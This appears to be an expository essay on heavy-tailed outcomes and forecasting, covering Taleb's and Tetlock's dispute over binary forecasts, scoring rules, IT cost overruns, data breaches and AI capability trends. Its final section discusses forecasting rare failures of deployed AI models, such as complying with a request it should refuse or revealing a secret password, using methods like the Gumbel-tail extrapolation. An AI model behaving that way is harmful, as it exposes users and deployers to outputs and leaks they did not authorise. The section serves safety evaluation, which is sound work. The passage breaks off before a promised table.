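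Evidence of a build-up is therefore more useful than size, but it is easy to find in hindsight. Sornette's bubble model has several adjustable parameters, so it can fit many price series once the crash date is known. A convincing test has to use warnings published in advance and count false alarms as well as successes.

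## Forecasting whether an event happens and forecasting how large it is

An insurer can estimate two quantities for next year's flood damage, X. The exceedance probability, P(X > K), is the probability that the damage exceeds some threshold K, such as $1 billion. The tail expectation is how much years with damage above K add to the average annual damage. It equals the mean of X when every outcome at or below K counts as zero.

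Any outcome above K consists of K plus an excess. The K part contributes K·P(X > K) to the tail expectation. The excess contributes the area under the survival function beyond K, for the same reason that the mean of a positive quantity is the area under the whole function. Therefore

tail expectation = K·P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx.

The first term, probability times threshold, needs only one point on the survival function, whereas the integral depends on the whole function beyond K. For a Pareto tail with α above 1, the integral of (L/x)^α from K upward is K·P(X > K)/(α-1), so

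tail expectation = K·P(X > K)·[1 + 1/(α-1)] = K·P(X > K)·α/(α-1).

Suppose damage has a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion in a given year. Multiplying this probability by the threshold gives $10 million a year. The tail expectation is $15 million a year if α = 3, $110 million if α = 1.1, and infinite if α is 1 or below.

The table shows the tail expectation divided by the product of the threshold and the probability of exceeding it, for thresholds that are exceeded more and more rarely. The normal distribution has a mean of zero, and the log-normal has s = 2.15, which makes it as unequal as American wealth.

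| Distribution | K exceeded once in 10 | Once in 100 | Once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Log-normal | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 (80/20) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Taleb (2020) proves in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that, as a threshold K rises, the ratio of the average outcome above K to K itself approaches 1 for thin tails and α/(α-1) for power laws with tail exponent α. The ratio also approaches 1 for the log-normal, but so slowly that it is still well above 1 at any threshold a forecaster is likely to use. Multiplying the probability of exceeding K by a single impact gives the exact expected payoff only when every outcome above K has the same impact, as with a fixed lottery prize.

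Probability and tail expectation can also move in opposite directions. In Taleb's example, the mean of a log-normal quantity stays fixed while s, the standard deviation of its logarithm, increases. The probability of exceeding the mean falls from 46% at s = 0.2 to 16% at s = 2 and 2% at s = 4, while the share of the mean that comes from outcomes above it rises from 54% to 84% and then 98%. Taleb compares this with risky start-ups, which are less likely to succeed but earn more if they do. He adds that the tail expectation can grow without limit as the probability goes to zero, but in this example it can't exceed the fixed mean.

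Someone can correctly forecast whether an event will happen and still make a bad decision. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the expected change is a fall of 2.3%, so a trader who thinks a rise is more likely should still bet on a fall. According to Taleb, Morgan Stanley correctly predicted a decline in property prices in 2007 but lost $10 billion, because its position gained from a small decline and lost from a large one.

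Taleb also uses the ratio to reinterpret experiments in which people seem to overestimate small probabilities. When people are asked how likely a flood is, they may also be thinking of the damage, which would raise their answers about sevenfold for an 80/20 quantity. This explanation is possible, but he reports no experiment that tests it.

### Bounded scores and unbounded losses

Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

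Every Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The average over n independent questions therefore has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). With 400 questions this bound is 0.025, whether the questions are about people's heights or deaths in wars.

Losses have no upper limit, unlike yes-or-no outcomes. Taleb shows in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that the probability of getting at least 50% more heads than expected in 1,000 fair coin flips is below one in 10¹⁸. By the single-draw formula, the average of 1,000 Pareto draws with α = 1.5 has about a 1.7% probability of exceeding the true mean by at least 50%. The formula estimates the chance that one draw is large enough to cause the whole excess.

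Bounded scores still have to be roughly independent, which scores on fifty questions about one war are not. Yes-or-no forecasts of rare events are also harder to check than the bounded score suggests, because estimating the probability of a rare event takes a great deal of data. If an event has probability p, its observed frequency in n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1-p)/n). For an event with an annual probability of one in 1,000, the standard error after 1,000 years is 0.001, as large as the probability itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the probability takes about 100,000 years. Taleb and colleagues state in their paper on single-point forecasts that the error shrinks faster than 1/n, but at a fixed threshold it shrinks only as 1/√n.

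### From an error in probability to an error in size

Some forecasters start from a probability and look for the size that matches it. An insurer might want enough reserves for all but the worst 1% of years. For a Pareto quantity, solving P = (L/K)^α for K gives

K = L·P^(-1/α).

Suppose the insurer picks a level that it believes losses exceed in 1% of years, but they actually exceed it in 2%. The level that losses do exceed in 1% of years is then 2^(1/α) times as high, which is 26% higher for α = 3, 88% higher for α = 1.1 and three times as high for α = 0.62, the estimate for pandemics. Under a normal distribution, it would be only 13% higher.

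Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, treat P as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(a-1), so the mean of K involves an integral of p^(a-1-1/α), which is finite only if α exceeds 1/a. The variance of K is finite only if α exceeds 2/a. If every value of P is equally likely, then a = 1 and K has an infinite mean whenever α is 1 or below, so a bounded error in the probability can produce an unbounded error in the size.

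The result depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to probabilities close to zero. With a = 5 and b = 495, for example, P is centred on 1%, and K has a finite mean and variance for any α above 0.4, which includes the central estimates for pandemics and wars. If the forecaster can rule out all probabilities below some positive level, K has an upper limit.

The result also applies only when the probability is fixed and the size is unknown. Tournament questions normally fix the size and ask for the probability, so the error can't exceed 1. For those questions, the main uncertainty about losses is how far they might exceed K.

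### The dispute over forecasting tournaments

Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had a long dispute about the distinction between an event's probability and its size. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a large contest on geopolitical questions sponsored by the American intelligence agency IARPA. The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters to avoid common biases, had them work in teams and prediction markets, and refined the algorithms that combined their forecasts. It also grouped the most accurate forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters".

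*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) divides predictions into "binaries", which have a yes-or-no outcome, and "vanilla" exposures, which can take many values. The terms come from options trading. The paper argues that most real exposures are vanilla, that extreme events and model errors affect vanilla exposures far more than binaries, and that people often confuse the two. Taleb's working paper uses the First World War as an example. A few observers foresaw a war between the great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people.

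Taleb's 2020 paper uses this distinction to argue against judging forecasters by Brier scores. Its premises are that the consequences of a decision usually depend on how large an event is, that most economic and social quantities have heavy tails, and that for power laws the tail expectation never approaches the probability of exceeding the threshold times the threshold. He concludes that being good at binary forecasts doesn't imply good results in practice, and claims that under some distributions a good record may even be a sign of bad results. The log-normal example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

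Taleb and colleagues criticised the tournaments directly in a footnote to their paper on single-point forecasts. They referred to a "superforecasters masquerade" and wrote that using tournaments instead of extreme value theory to build survival functions for tails violates elementary probability theory.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, never to estimate tails. They focused on such questions because forecasters learn from quick feedback. The organisers chose events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, such as the Assad regime in Syria collapsing in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival teams and a prediction market for analysts with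 classified information.

This answers the footnote's claim about the purpose of the tournaments. It doesn't justify citing the same scores as evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, and Tetlock and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but that nobody had tested this, so neither side knew at what probability the benefit would disappear.

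Tetlock and colleagues also argued that the two programmes are complementary. Society can't prepare fully for every possible disaster, so any choice between precautions depends on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Taleb and colleagues had conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could identify the frivolous claims without judging how likely the risks are. They suggested that short-term questions about small events, such as naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, could give early warning of large ones.

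In their reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the programmes complement each other for fat-tailed quantities. They argued that skill at predicting P(X > K) provides "no information" about the tail expectation, and that people who manage risk need the shape of the whole distribution. They also asked for proof that more accurate probabilities help decision makers, for instance when an estimate of conflict in the South China Sea moves from 15% to 17%.

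The "no information" claim is too strong. If α is above 1 and stays the same, the tail expectation is proportional to P(X > K), so a forecaster who correctly raises the probability from 1% to 10% also raises the tail expectation tenfold. Calculating the tail expectation requires α as well as the probability, and where α may have changed, the probability can be misleading, as in the log-normal example.

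How useful a better estimate is depends on the decision. It changes what someone should do only if the probability at which action becomes worthwhile lies between the old estimate and the new one. A change from 15% to 17% will seldom meet this condition. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example more favourable to forecasting, in which intelligence briefings in late 2019 raise a president's estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

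Both sides also made weak arguments from track records. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the performance of his investment strategy. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single record proves nothing, but then made the same kind of argument by asking why good forecasters aren't rich.

The two sides agree on more of the statistics than their tone suggests. Both accept that probability and expected harm are different quantities, and that estimating a tail requires different methods from those used in the IARPA tournaments. In his working paper, Taleb also accepts that people can become good at binary forecasts over short periods with rapid feedback. The two sides still disagree about whether this skill carries over to rare events at all, and whether better probabilities are worth having when the size of the loss is unknown.

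### Several thresholds or a whole distribution

One remedy is for an organiser to ask about several thresholds instead of one, such as whether damage will exceed $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. The answers give four points on the survival function, which the organiser can use with the identity at the start of this section to estimate the tail expectation.

Taleb objects that no finite set of yes-or-no bets can reproduce an open-ended loss, because the loss keeps growing above the highest threshold. How much this matters depends on the tail exponent α. For a Pareto tail, the share of the tail expectation above K that comes from outcomes above 1,000K is 1,000^(1-α), or one in a million for α = 3, 3% for α = 1.5, 33% for α = 1.16 and 50% for α = 1.1. If the loss has a known cap, as with an insurance policy that pays at most $1 trillion, bets with closely spaced thresholds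 up to the cap are enough.

Without a cap, the forecaster has to extrapolate, and the result is very sensitive to the probabilities they give. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability of damage above $1 billion. The next table shows how the tail expectation above $1 billion depends on their probability of damage above $10 billion, assuming a Pareto tail.

| Probability of damage above $10 billion | Implied α | Tail expectation |
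|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | $200 million |
| 0.5% | 1.30 | $430 million |
| 0.8% | 1.10 | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 1 | infinite |

Few people can tell a 0.8% chance from a 1% chance by judgement alone, yet the expected loss is finite at 0.8% and infinite at 1%. Asking about several thresholds is still useful, because forecasters must then state what they believe about the tail, and readers can see how sensitive the expected loss is to small changes in those probabilities.

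Forecasters could also state a whole distribution. Commenting on Taleb's argument, the statistician Andrew Gelman said that point forecasts are close to useless and distributional forecasts are really hard. Taleb and colleagues replied that the problem is worse, because a distribution built from past frequencies stops at the largest event on record. They recommend estimating α to extrapolate beyond that event. But Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for pandemics had a wide 95% interval. The tail expectation is 2.5 times probability times threshold at the interval's upper end (α = 1.67), and at the lower end it is finite only because the world's population is limited.

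### What scoring rules can check

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Even with a proper scoring rule, a realistic number of questions may not be enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

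Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of one in 1,000. A forecaster who always gives the right probability has an expected Brier score of 0.000999, and one who always says zero has an expected score of 0.001. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 16,000 independent events. For a small probability p, the number needed is about 16/p.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for tail risks because it heavily penalizes tiny probabilities for events that happen. The forecaster who always says zero gets an infinite penalty the first time an event occurs, on average after 1,000 questions. But because the penalty has no upper limit, the average score loses the stability of a bounded score. The logarithmic score is also little better than the Brier score at detecting moderate errors. If the true probability is 0.8%, showing by the same standard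 that a forecast of 0.8% is better than one of 0.5% takes about 14,000 questions with the Brier score and 12,000 with the logarithmic score. In the flood example, those two forecasts implied tail expectations of $1.1 billion and $430 million.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common way to score forecasts of whole distributions. It integrates the Brier score over every possible threshold x, where the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast of P(X > x) and the outcome (1 if X exceeded x, 0 if it didn't). It requires distributions with a finite mean, so it can't be used for an uncapped power law with α of 1 or below.

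Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove more generally that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a wrong tail exponent, because two distributions can have very different tails and almost the same expected score. Suppose one forecaster gives a normal distribution, and another gives the same distribution except for a one-in-a-million chance that the outcome comes from a Cauchy distribution instead. The first forecast has a thin tail, while the second has a tail exponent of 1. But even if the second forecast is right, 1,000 observations have only a 0.1% chance of including any draw from the Cauchy distribution.

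*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends this work and concludes that proper scoring rules offer no advantage for deciding whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. Scores can still compare forecasts over the range of sizes that occur often enough to be observed. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives a score for the part of a distribution beyond a chosen quantile, such as the worst 5% of outcomes. This score rewards honest forecasts of that part but can't replace missing observations of extreme events.

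Organisers can't make up for the shortage by scoring forecasts only after disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 1% every year while another says 90%. In disaster years, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better, since lower is better. Over all years, their average scores are 0.01 and 0.80. Lerch and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), warn that always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy when people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts by their outcomes creates a bias. Organisers therefore have to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and score all of them, including the many where nothing happened.

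## Which technological outcomes have fat tails

We can't estimate a tail exponent from forecast scores when extreme events are rare, so it helps to know what process produces an outcome. Several processes produce heavy tails from thin-tailed inputs, and all of them occur in technology.

### Processes that produce heavy tails

Multiplying many independent random factors produces an approximately log-normal distribution. Suppose a new product's sales either rise by 50% or fall by 40% each year, with equal probability and independently of earlier years. The logarithm of sales after 20 years is the logarithm of initial sales plus 20 independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is approximately normal, so sales are approximately log-normal. The average factor is 1.05, so mean sales grow to 1.05^20, or 2.65 times the initial level. Median sales fall to (1.5 × 0.6)^10, or 0.35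 times the initial level, and only 13% of products end up above the mean. The approximation fails in the far tail because sales in this example cannot grow more than about 3,300-fold, whereas a log-normal has no upper limit.

Growth in proportion to size can produce a power law if lifetimes are random. Suppose new firms appear at a constant rate, start at size L and grow at a rate g, while a fraction d of all firms closes each year. The age T of a firm picked at random then has an exponential distribution, with P(T > t) = e^(-dt). Its size is X = Le^(gT), so

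P(X > x) = P(T > ln(x/L)/g) = (L/x)^(d/g).

The tail exponent is α = d/g, where d is the rate at which firms close and g is the rate at which surviving firms grow. If 10% of firms close each year and the rest grow by 8%, α is 1.25 and the mean firm size is finite. If the two rates are equal, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. Statisticians call a power law with α near 1 Zipf's law, and it roughly describes the sizes of firms and cities.

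Uncertainty about the variance also fattens tails. If a forecaster estimates the variance of a normal quantity from m observations, the forecast error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of m-1. With five observations, an error of more than five estimated standard deviations in one direction has a probability of one in 270, compared with one in 3.5 million if the variance were known. This fat tail comes from the forecaster's uncertainty and becomes thinner as data accumulate. If the variance itself changes, as it does for share prices between calm and turbulent periods, the tail stays heavier however much data there is.

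In a cascade, one failure causes others. If each failure causes R further failures on average, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1-R) when R is below 1. That is 2 failures for R = 0.5 and 100 for R = 0.99. When R is exactly 1, the total follows a power law with α = 0.5, provided the number of failures each one causes has finite variance. When R is just below 1, the total follows the same power law up to a cut-off and then falls much faster. A system near the critical value can therefore look fat-tailed throughout the available data and still have a finite mean.

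### Growth rates and the length of tasks AI can do

Modest disagreement about a growth rate can lead to very different forecasts of size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each fitted to a different period. The table shows what each implies if it continues.

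| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 170-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 2,300-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 91,000-fold |

The longest doubling time among the three trends is only 2.2 times the shortest, but the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 23 after two years and 530 after four. If a forecaster gives the trends equal weight, the median forecast for two years is 48-fold growth and the mean is 120-fold, because the fastest trend contributes five sixths of the mean.

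The statistical error bars don't cover this disagreement. For the trend since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold over two years. Both other trends lie outside that range. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which implies 100-fold growth instead of 300-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

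Forecasters disagree about which trend to extend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made a month earlier already seem much too conservative. The best model measured at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, while the trend since 2024 would give nearly 90 hours after a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful outputs, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

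Wide disagreement doesn't imply a fat tail. If the number of doublings over two years has a normal distribution, the growth factor is log-normal and its mean is finite. But if a forecaster puts a normal distribution on the doubling time itself, it gives some weight to doubling times arbitrarily close to zero, so the mean growth factor is infinite. The two forecasts can have almost the same median and 95% range.

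### Returns to innovation

In 2000 the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff reported on eight datasets on inventions and innovations. In each, the most valuable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Under a Pareto distribution, these two shares correspond to α = 1.47 and α = 1.03. But a log-normal distribution gives the same shares with s = 1.23 and s = 2.76, so we can't tell from this kind of concentration which distribution is right.

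The two distributions differ more at the very top. In the most unequal case, the top 1% of inventions would earn 87% of all returns under the Pareto distribution and 67% under the log-normal. Harhoff, Scherer and Katrin Vopel compared how well several distributions fit the values that owners put on German patents, and found that a log-normal fit best. This is evidence against a power law for patent values, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of innovation follow one.

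A log-normal has a finite variance, but an investor's average return may still be hard to predict. The average return on 1,000 independent inventions has a standard error of 6% of the mean if s = 1.23, and 140% if s = 2.76. Venture capital funds face the same problem with far fewer companies. If returns follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and each fund holds 30 companies, half of the funds would hold none that returned more than 12 times the minimum return, although companies above that level account for 29% of the expected return.

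### Cost overruns of IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on IT projects that private firms and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The ratio of actual to estimated cost was available for 4,677 projects. Its median was 1.0 and its mean was 1.8, so the typical project kept to its budget while the average overrun was 80%. The highest ratio was 280, for a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

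They used Clauset and colleagues' procedure to fit a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their budget. The tail exponent was α = 1.3, with a standard error of 0.06 (they report the exponent of the density, 2.3). If this power law continues indefinitely, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. The fit passed two tests, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.27. A p-value here is the probability of a fit at least this poor if the power law is true.

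The evidence against a log-normal is fairly strong. The same two tests rejected it, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, and a direct comparison also favoured the power law. But that comparison covered every project over budget, so it tests the shape of small overruns as well as the tail. *Author's clarification* (2023), a note on the sample sizes, gives the number of these projects as 1,870. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found a log-normal for delays in 106 software projects at one company.

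They also claim that the average overrun doesn't exist, because the estimated α falls below 1 when the threshold is between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget. This doesn't follow, because whether a mean is finite depends on how the tail behaves as outcomes grow without limit, and their estimates rise above 1 again at higher thresholds. Only about 100 projects lie that far out, so an estimate near 1 has a standard error of about 0.1.

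*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim again, finding that IT is the only one of 23 project types with α at or below 1. Percival's summary of that article, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives a value of 0.92 and a sample of 5,360 IT projects. Even for an exact power law, distinguishing 0.92 from 1 takes about 500 projects in the tail. The gap between 0.92 and the earlier estimate of 1.3 also suggests that the result depends on how researchers define and fit the tail.

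IT projects exceed their budgets relatively infrequently, but some do so by very large amounts. In Percival's figures, 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. However, 18% of IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun among those projects was 453%. They alone add 82 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects. Someone who forecast only whether a project would exceed its budget would miss this and rate IT among the safest types.

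The average overrun also varied greatly between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average of 27% for 1,471 projects. One in six of these projects overran by 200% on average, so the others must have finished about 8% under budget on average. We would expect a change like the rise from 27% to 80% in the larger sample if the variance is infinite, though a different mix of projects could also explain it.

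The project with the highest ratio cost less than half a million dollars, a small sum for a finance ministry. But the ratios had similar tails for small, medium and large budgets, so large projects seem to run the same risk. The most expensive project in the 2022 data cost $8.7 billion, 15% of the sample's total. Delays were less extreme than costs. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the tail exponent was 2.3, which implies a finite variance.

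Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from cascades, in which a problem in one component raises the cost of others connected to it. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. In each project, one random component ran over budget by up to 280 times its planned cost, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, directly or indirectly. The tail of total costs, above 28.7 times the budget, had α = 1.5.

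The simulation provides weak support for a power law. Its p-value was 0.07, and Clauset and colleagues recommend ruling out a power law when the p-value is below 0.1. Each component could affect 1.5 others on average, above the critical value of 1, so a cascade would tend either to stop early or to spread through much of the system. Cascades can produce enormous overruns, but the simulation doesn't show that they caused the overruns in the data.

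### Losses from data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. The largest exposed more than 90 million records at the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 records, the size of a breach followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. With this exponent, the mean would be infinite if breaches had no upper limit, and doubling the number of breaches multiplies the total number of records exposed by about 2.7. The average breach therefore appears to become larger over time even if computer security doesn't change. The power law fit the data as well as a stretched exponential, a more flexible heavy-tailed distribution that includes the power law as a limiting case, but this comparison doesn't rule out a log-normal.

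The sizes of organisations may explain the tail. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses at universities and companies grew as S^1.3, where S is the number of employees. Organisation sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, so P(S > s) is proportional to 1/s. If the size of a breach is proportional to S^1.3, then the probability that it exceeds x is proportional to x^(-1/1.3), which gives α = 0.77, within the margin of error of the measured value. The growth of organisations would then produce the tail without any cascade of failures.

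*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) updated the analysis with 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were less than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for over 99% of the records lost. The number of large breaches per year hardly changed, but their sizes increased. The best model was a Pareto distribution with a maximum size, and its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Again, the paper compared versions of the Pareto distribution with each other, not with a log-normal.

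Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum size of a breach at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in five years. This maximum makes the mean finite, at about 6 million records per large breach in 2015. A maximum ten times as high would make the mean about four times as large. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a theft in 2013 had affected all three billion of its user accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum. The theft happened within the period of the data, but nobody had disclosed it. The largest recorded event is a poor guide to the upper limit when larger events may be missing from the record.

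The financial loss from a data breach can have a different tail from the number of records lost. If the loss is proportional to the number of records raised to a power c, its tail exponent is α/c, where α is the tail exponent of the number of records. With α = 0.7 and a constant cost per record, c is 1 and the mean loss is infinite without a cap. But if the cost per record falls in larger breaches so that c is 0.5, the exponent is 1.4 and the mean is finite. An insurer therefore can't infer the tail of its claims from the number of records alone.

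### Technologies whose costs fall steadily

Costs of established technologies have been much easier to forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk that changes each year by a constant μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend for τ years.

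The forecast error has two sources. The shocks over τ years add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies its error by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. If the shocks are independent, the total is

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the error in the trend contributes as much variance as the shocks after five years and four times as much after twenty years. The forecasts of AI time horizons had the same problem, because the choice of growth rate mattered more than random variation around the trend.

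Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to milk production. For each past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. After adjusting for the horizon and each technology's volatility, they found that the errors fitted a Student t distribution, as expected if the shocks are normal and the forecaster has to estimate their variance. They found little evidence of tails heavier than that.

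Successive shocks were positively correlated, and without a correction for this, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation to match the observed errors, so the good fit isn't a fully independent test. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than they had forecast.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production instead of time. In most cases the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so switching methods would have avoided few of the large errors.

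The choice of technologies makes progress look more predictable than it was. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by nearly 14% a year in their data. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would fail to improve, but the error bars were tested only on technologies whose costs were already known to have fallen.

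Even for these technologies, a forecast of the average cost is less reliable than one of the median, because the cost is log-normal. For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, the model gives a median of $0.15 and a mean of $0.26 in 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. Beyond about 60 years, the mean rises while the median keeps falling, because growing uncertainty raises the mean faster than the downward trend lowers it. If the forecaster also treats the volatility K as unknown, the logarithm of the cost has a Student t distribution and the mean cost is infinite at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, which avoids this problem.

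### Abrupt jumps

Sudden jumps sometimes interrupt steady technological trends. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for them and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. It also listed 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Because the group looked for likely cases, these counts don't give the frequency of jumps across all technologies.

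The random-walk model can't produce jumps of this size. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology that improves by 10% a year typically has yearly shocks of about the same size, so a century of progress in one year would be a shock of about 100 standard deviations. The two findings are compatible because the cost data follow one product at a time, while many jumps happen when a new technology replaces an old one, as the telegraph replaced letters carried by ship. The error bars for an established product therefore don't cover the arrival of its successor.

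### Fat-tailed, not fat-tailed or undecided

Cost overruns of IT projects and the number of records lost in data breaches have fat tails over the range of sizes observed so far. Yearly changes in the logarithm of cost do not have fat tails, at least for established technologies that are improving. It is still undecided whether returns to innovation, the financial cost of breaches and the size of technological jumps have fat tails. In the table, an exponent in brackets holds only if the quantity follows a Pareto distribution.

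| Outcome | Tail exponent α | Have researchers ruled out a log-normal? | Is the mean finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cost relative to budget | 1.3, or 0.92 in later work | Largely | Undecided |
| IT delays | 2.3 | No | Yes |
| Records lost per breach | 0.7, or 0.37 to 0.57 with a maximum size | No | Only because of an upper limit |
| Money lost per breach | Unknown | No | Undecided |
| Returns to inventions | (1.03 to 1.47) | No, and it fits German patents best | Probably |
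| Cost of an established, improving technology | None | No, and it fits well | Yes, if the volatility is known |
| Growth in AI time horizons | Unknown | No | Depends on how the forecaster models the growth rate |
| Size of technological jumps | Unknown | No | Undecided |

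## Forecasting the rarest failures of a deployed AI model

A developer may test an AI model on thousands or even millions of inputs before release, but users may send it billions, so its worst failures may never appear in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that, on one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

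A test without failures is weak evidence that a model will fail only a few times in billions of uses. If a model fails on none of m independent test inputs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/m, because (1 - 3/m)^m is about e^(-3), or 5%. A million tests without a failure are therefore compatible with about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. To get a tighter limit without running billions of tests, a forecaster has to learn more from each test than whether the model failed.

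### From test queries to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a model comes to failing in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model usually chooses its reply partly at random, so the same query can produce acceptable replies most of the time and a failure occasionally. The paper calls the probability p that a query produces the failure the query's elicitation probability.

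Researchers can calculate the probability of one exact reply without drawing any samples. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. A single pass through the model can therefore measure even a probability of one in a million. But the same failure can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording understates the total probability of the failure.

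Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = -ln(-ln p).

The score is -2.6 when p is one in a million and 0.37 when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Any extrapolated score therefore converts back into a valid probability.

They then take the ten highest scores from the test and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 test queries, about one query in 1,000 should exceed the highest score, about two in 1,000 the second highest, and so on. Through these ten points they fit a straight line,

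ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = -(ln n + b)/a,

and extending the line to the number of queries expected in deployment gives the forecast.

This is called the Gumbel-tail method because the line is approximately straight for many distributions whose largest values have a Gumbel limit. If ψ has an exponential tail, then e^ψ, which equals 1/(-ln p), follows a power law with α = -a. The method is therefore closely related to the Hill estimator, which also treats the logarithms of the largest values as exponential.

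Suppose a chat model has to keep a password secret. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-100-million chance of revealing the password, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-million chance. The table extends the line through these two points.

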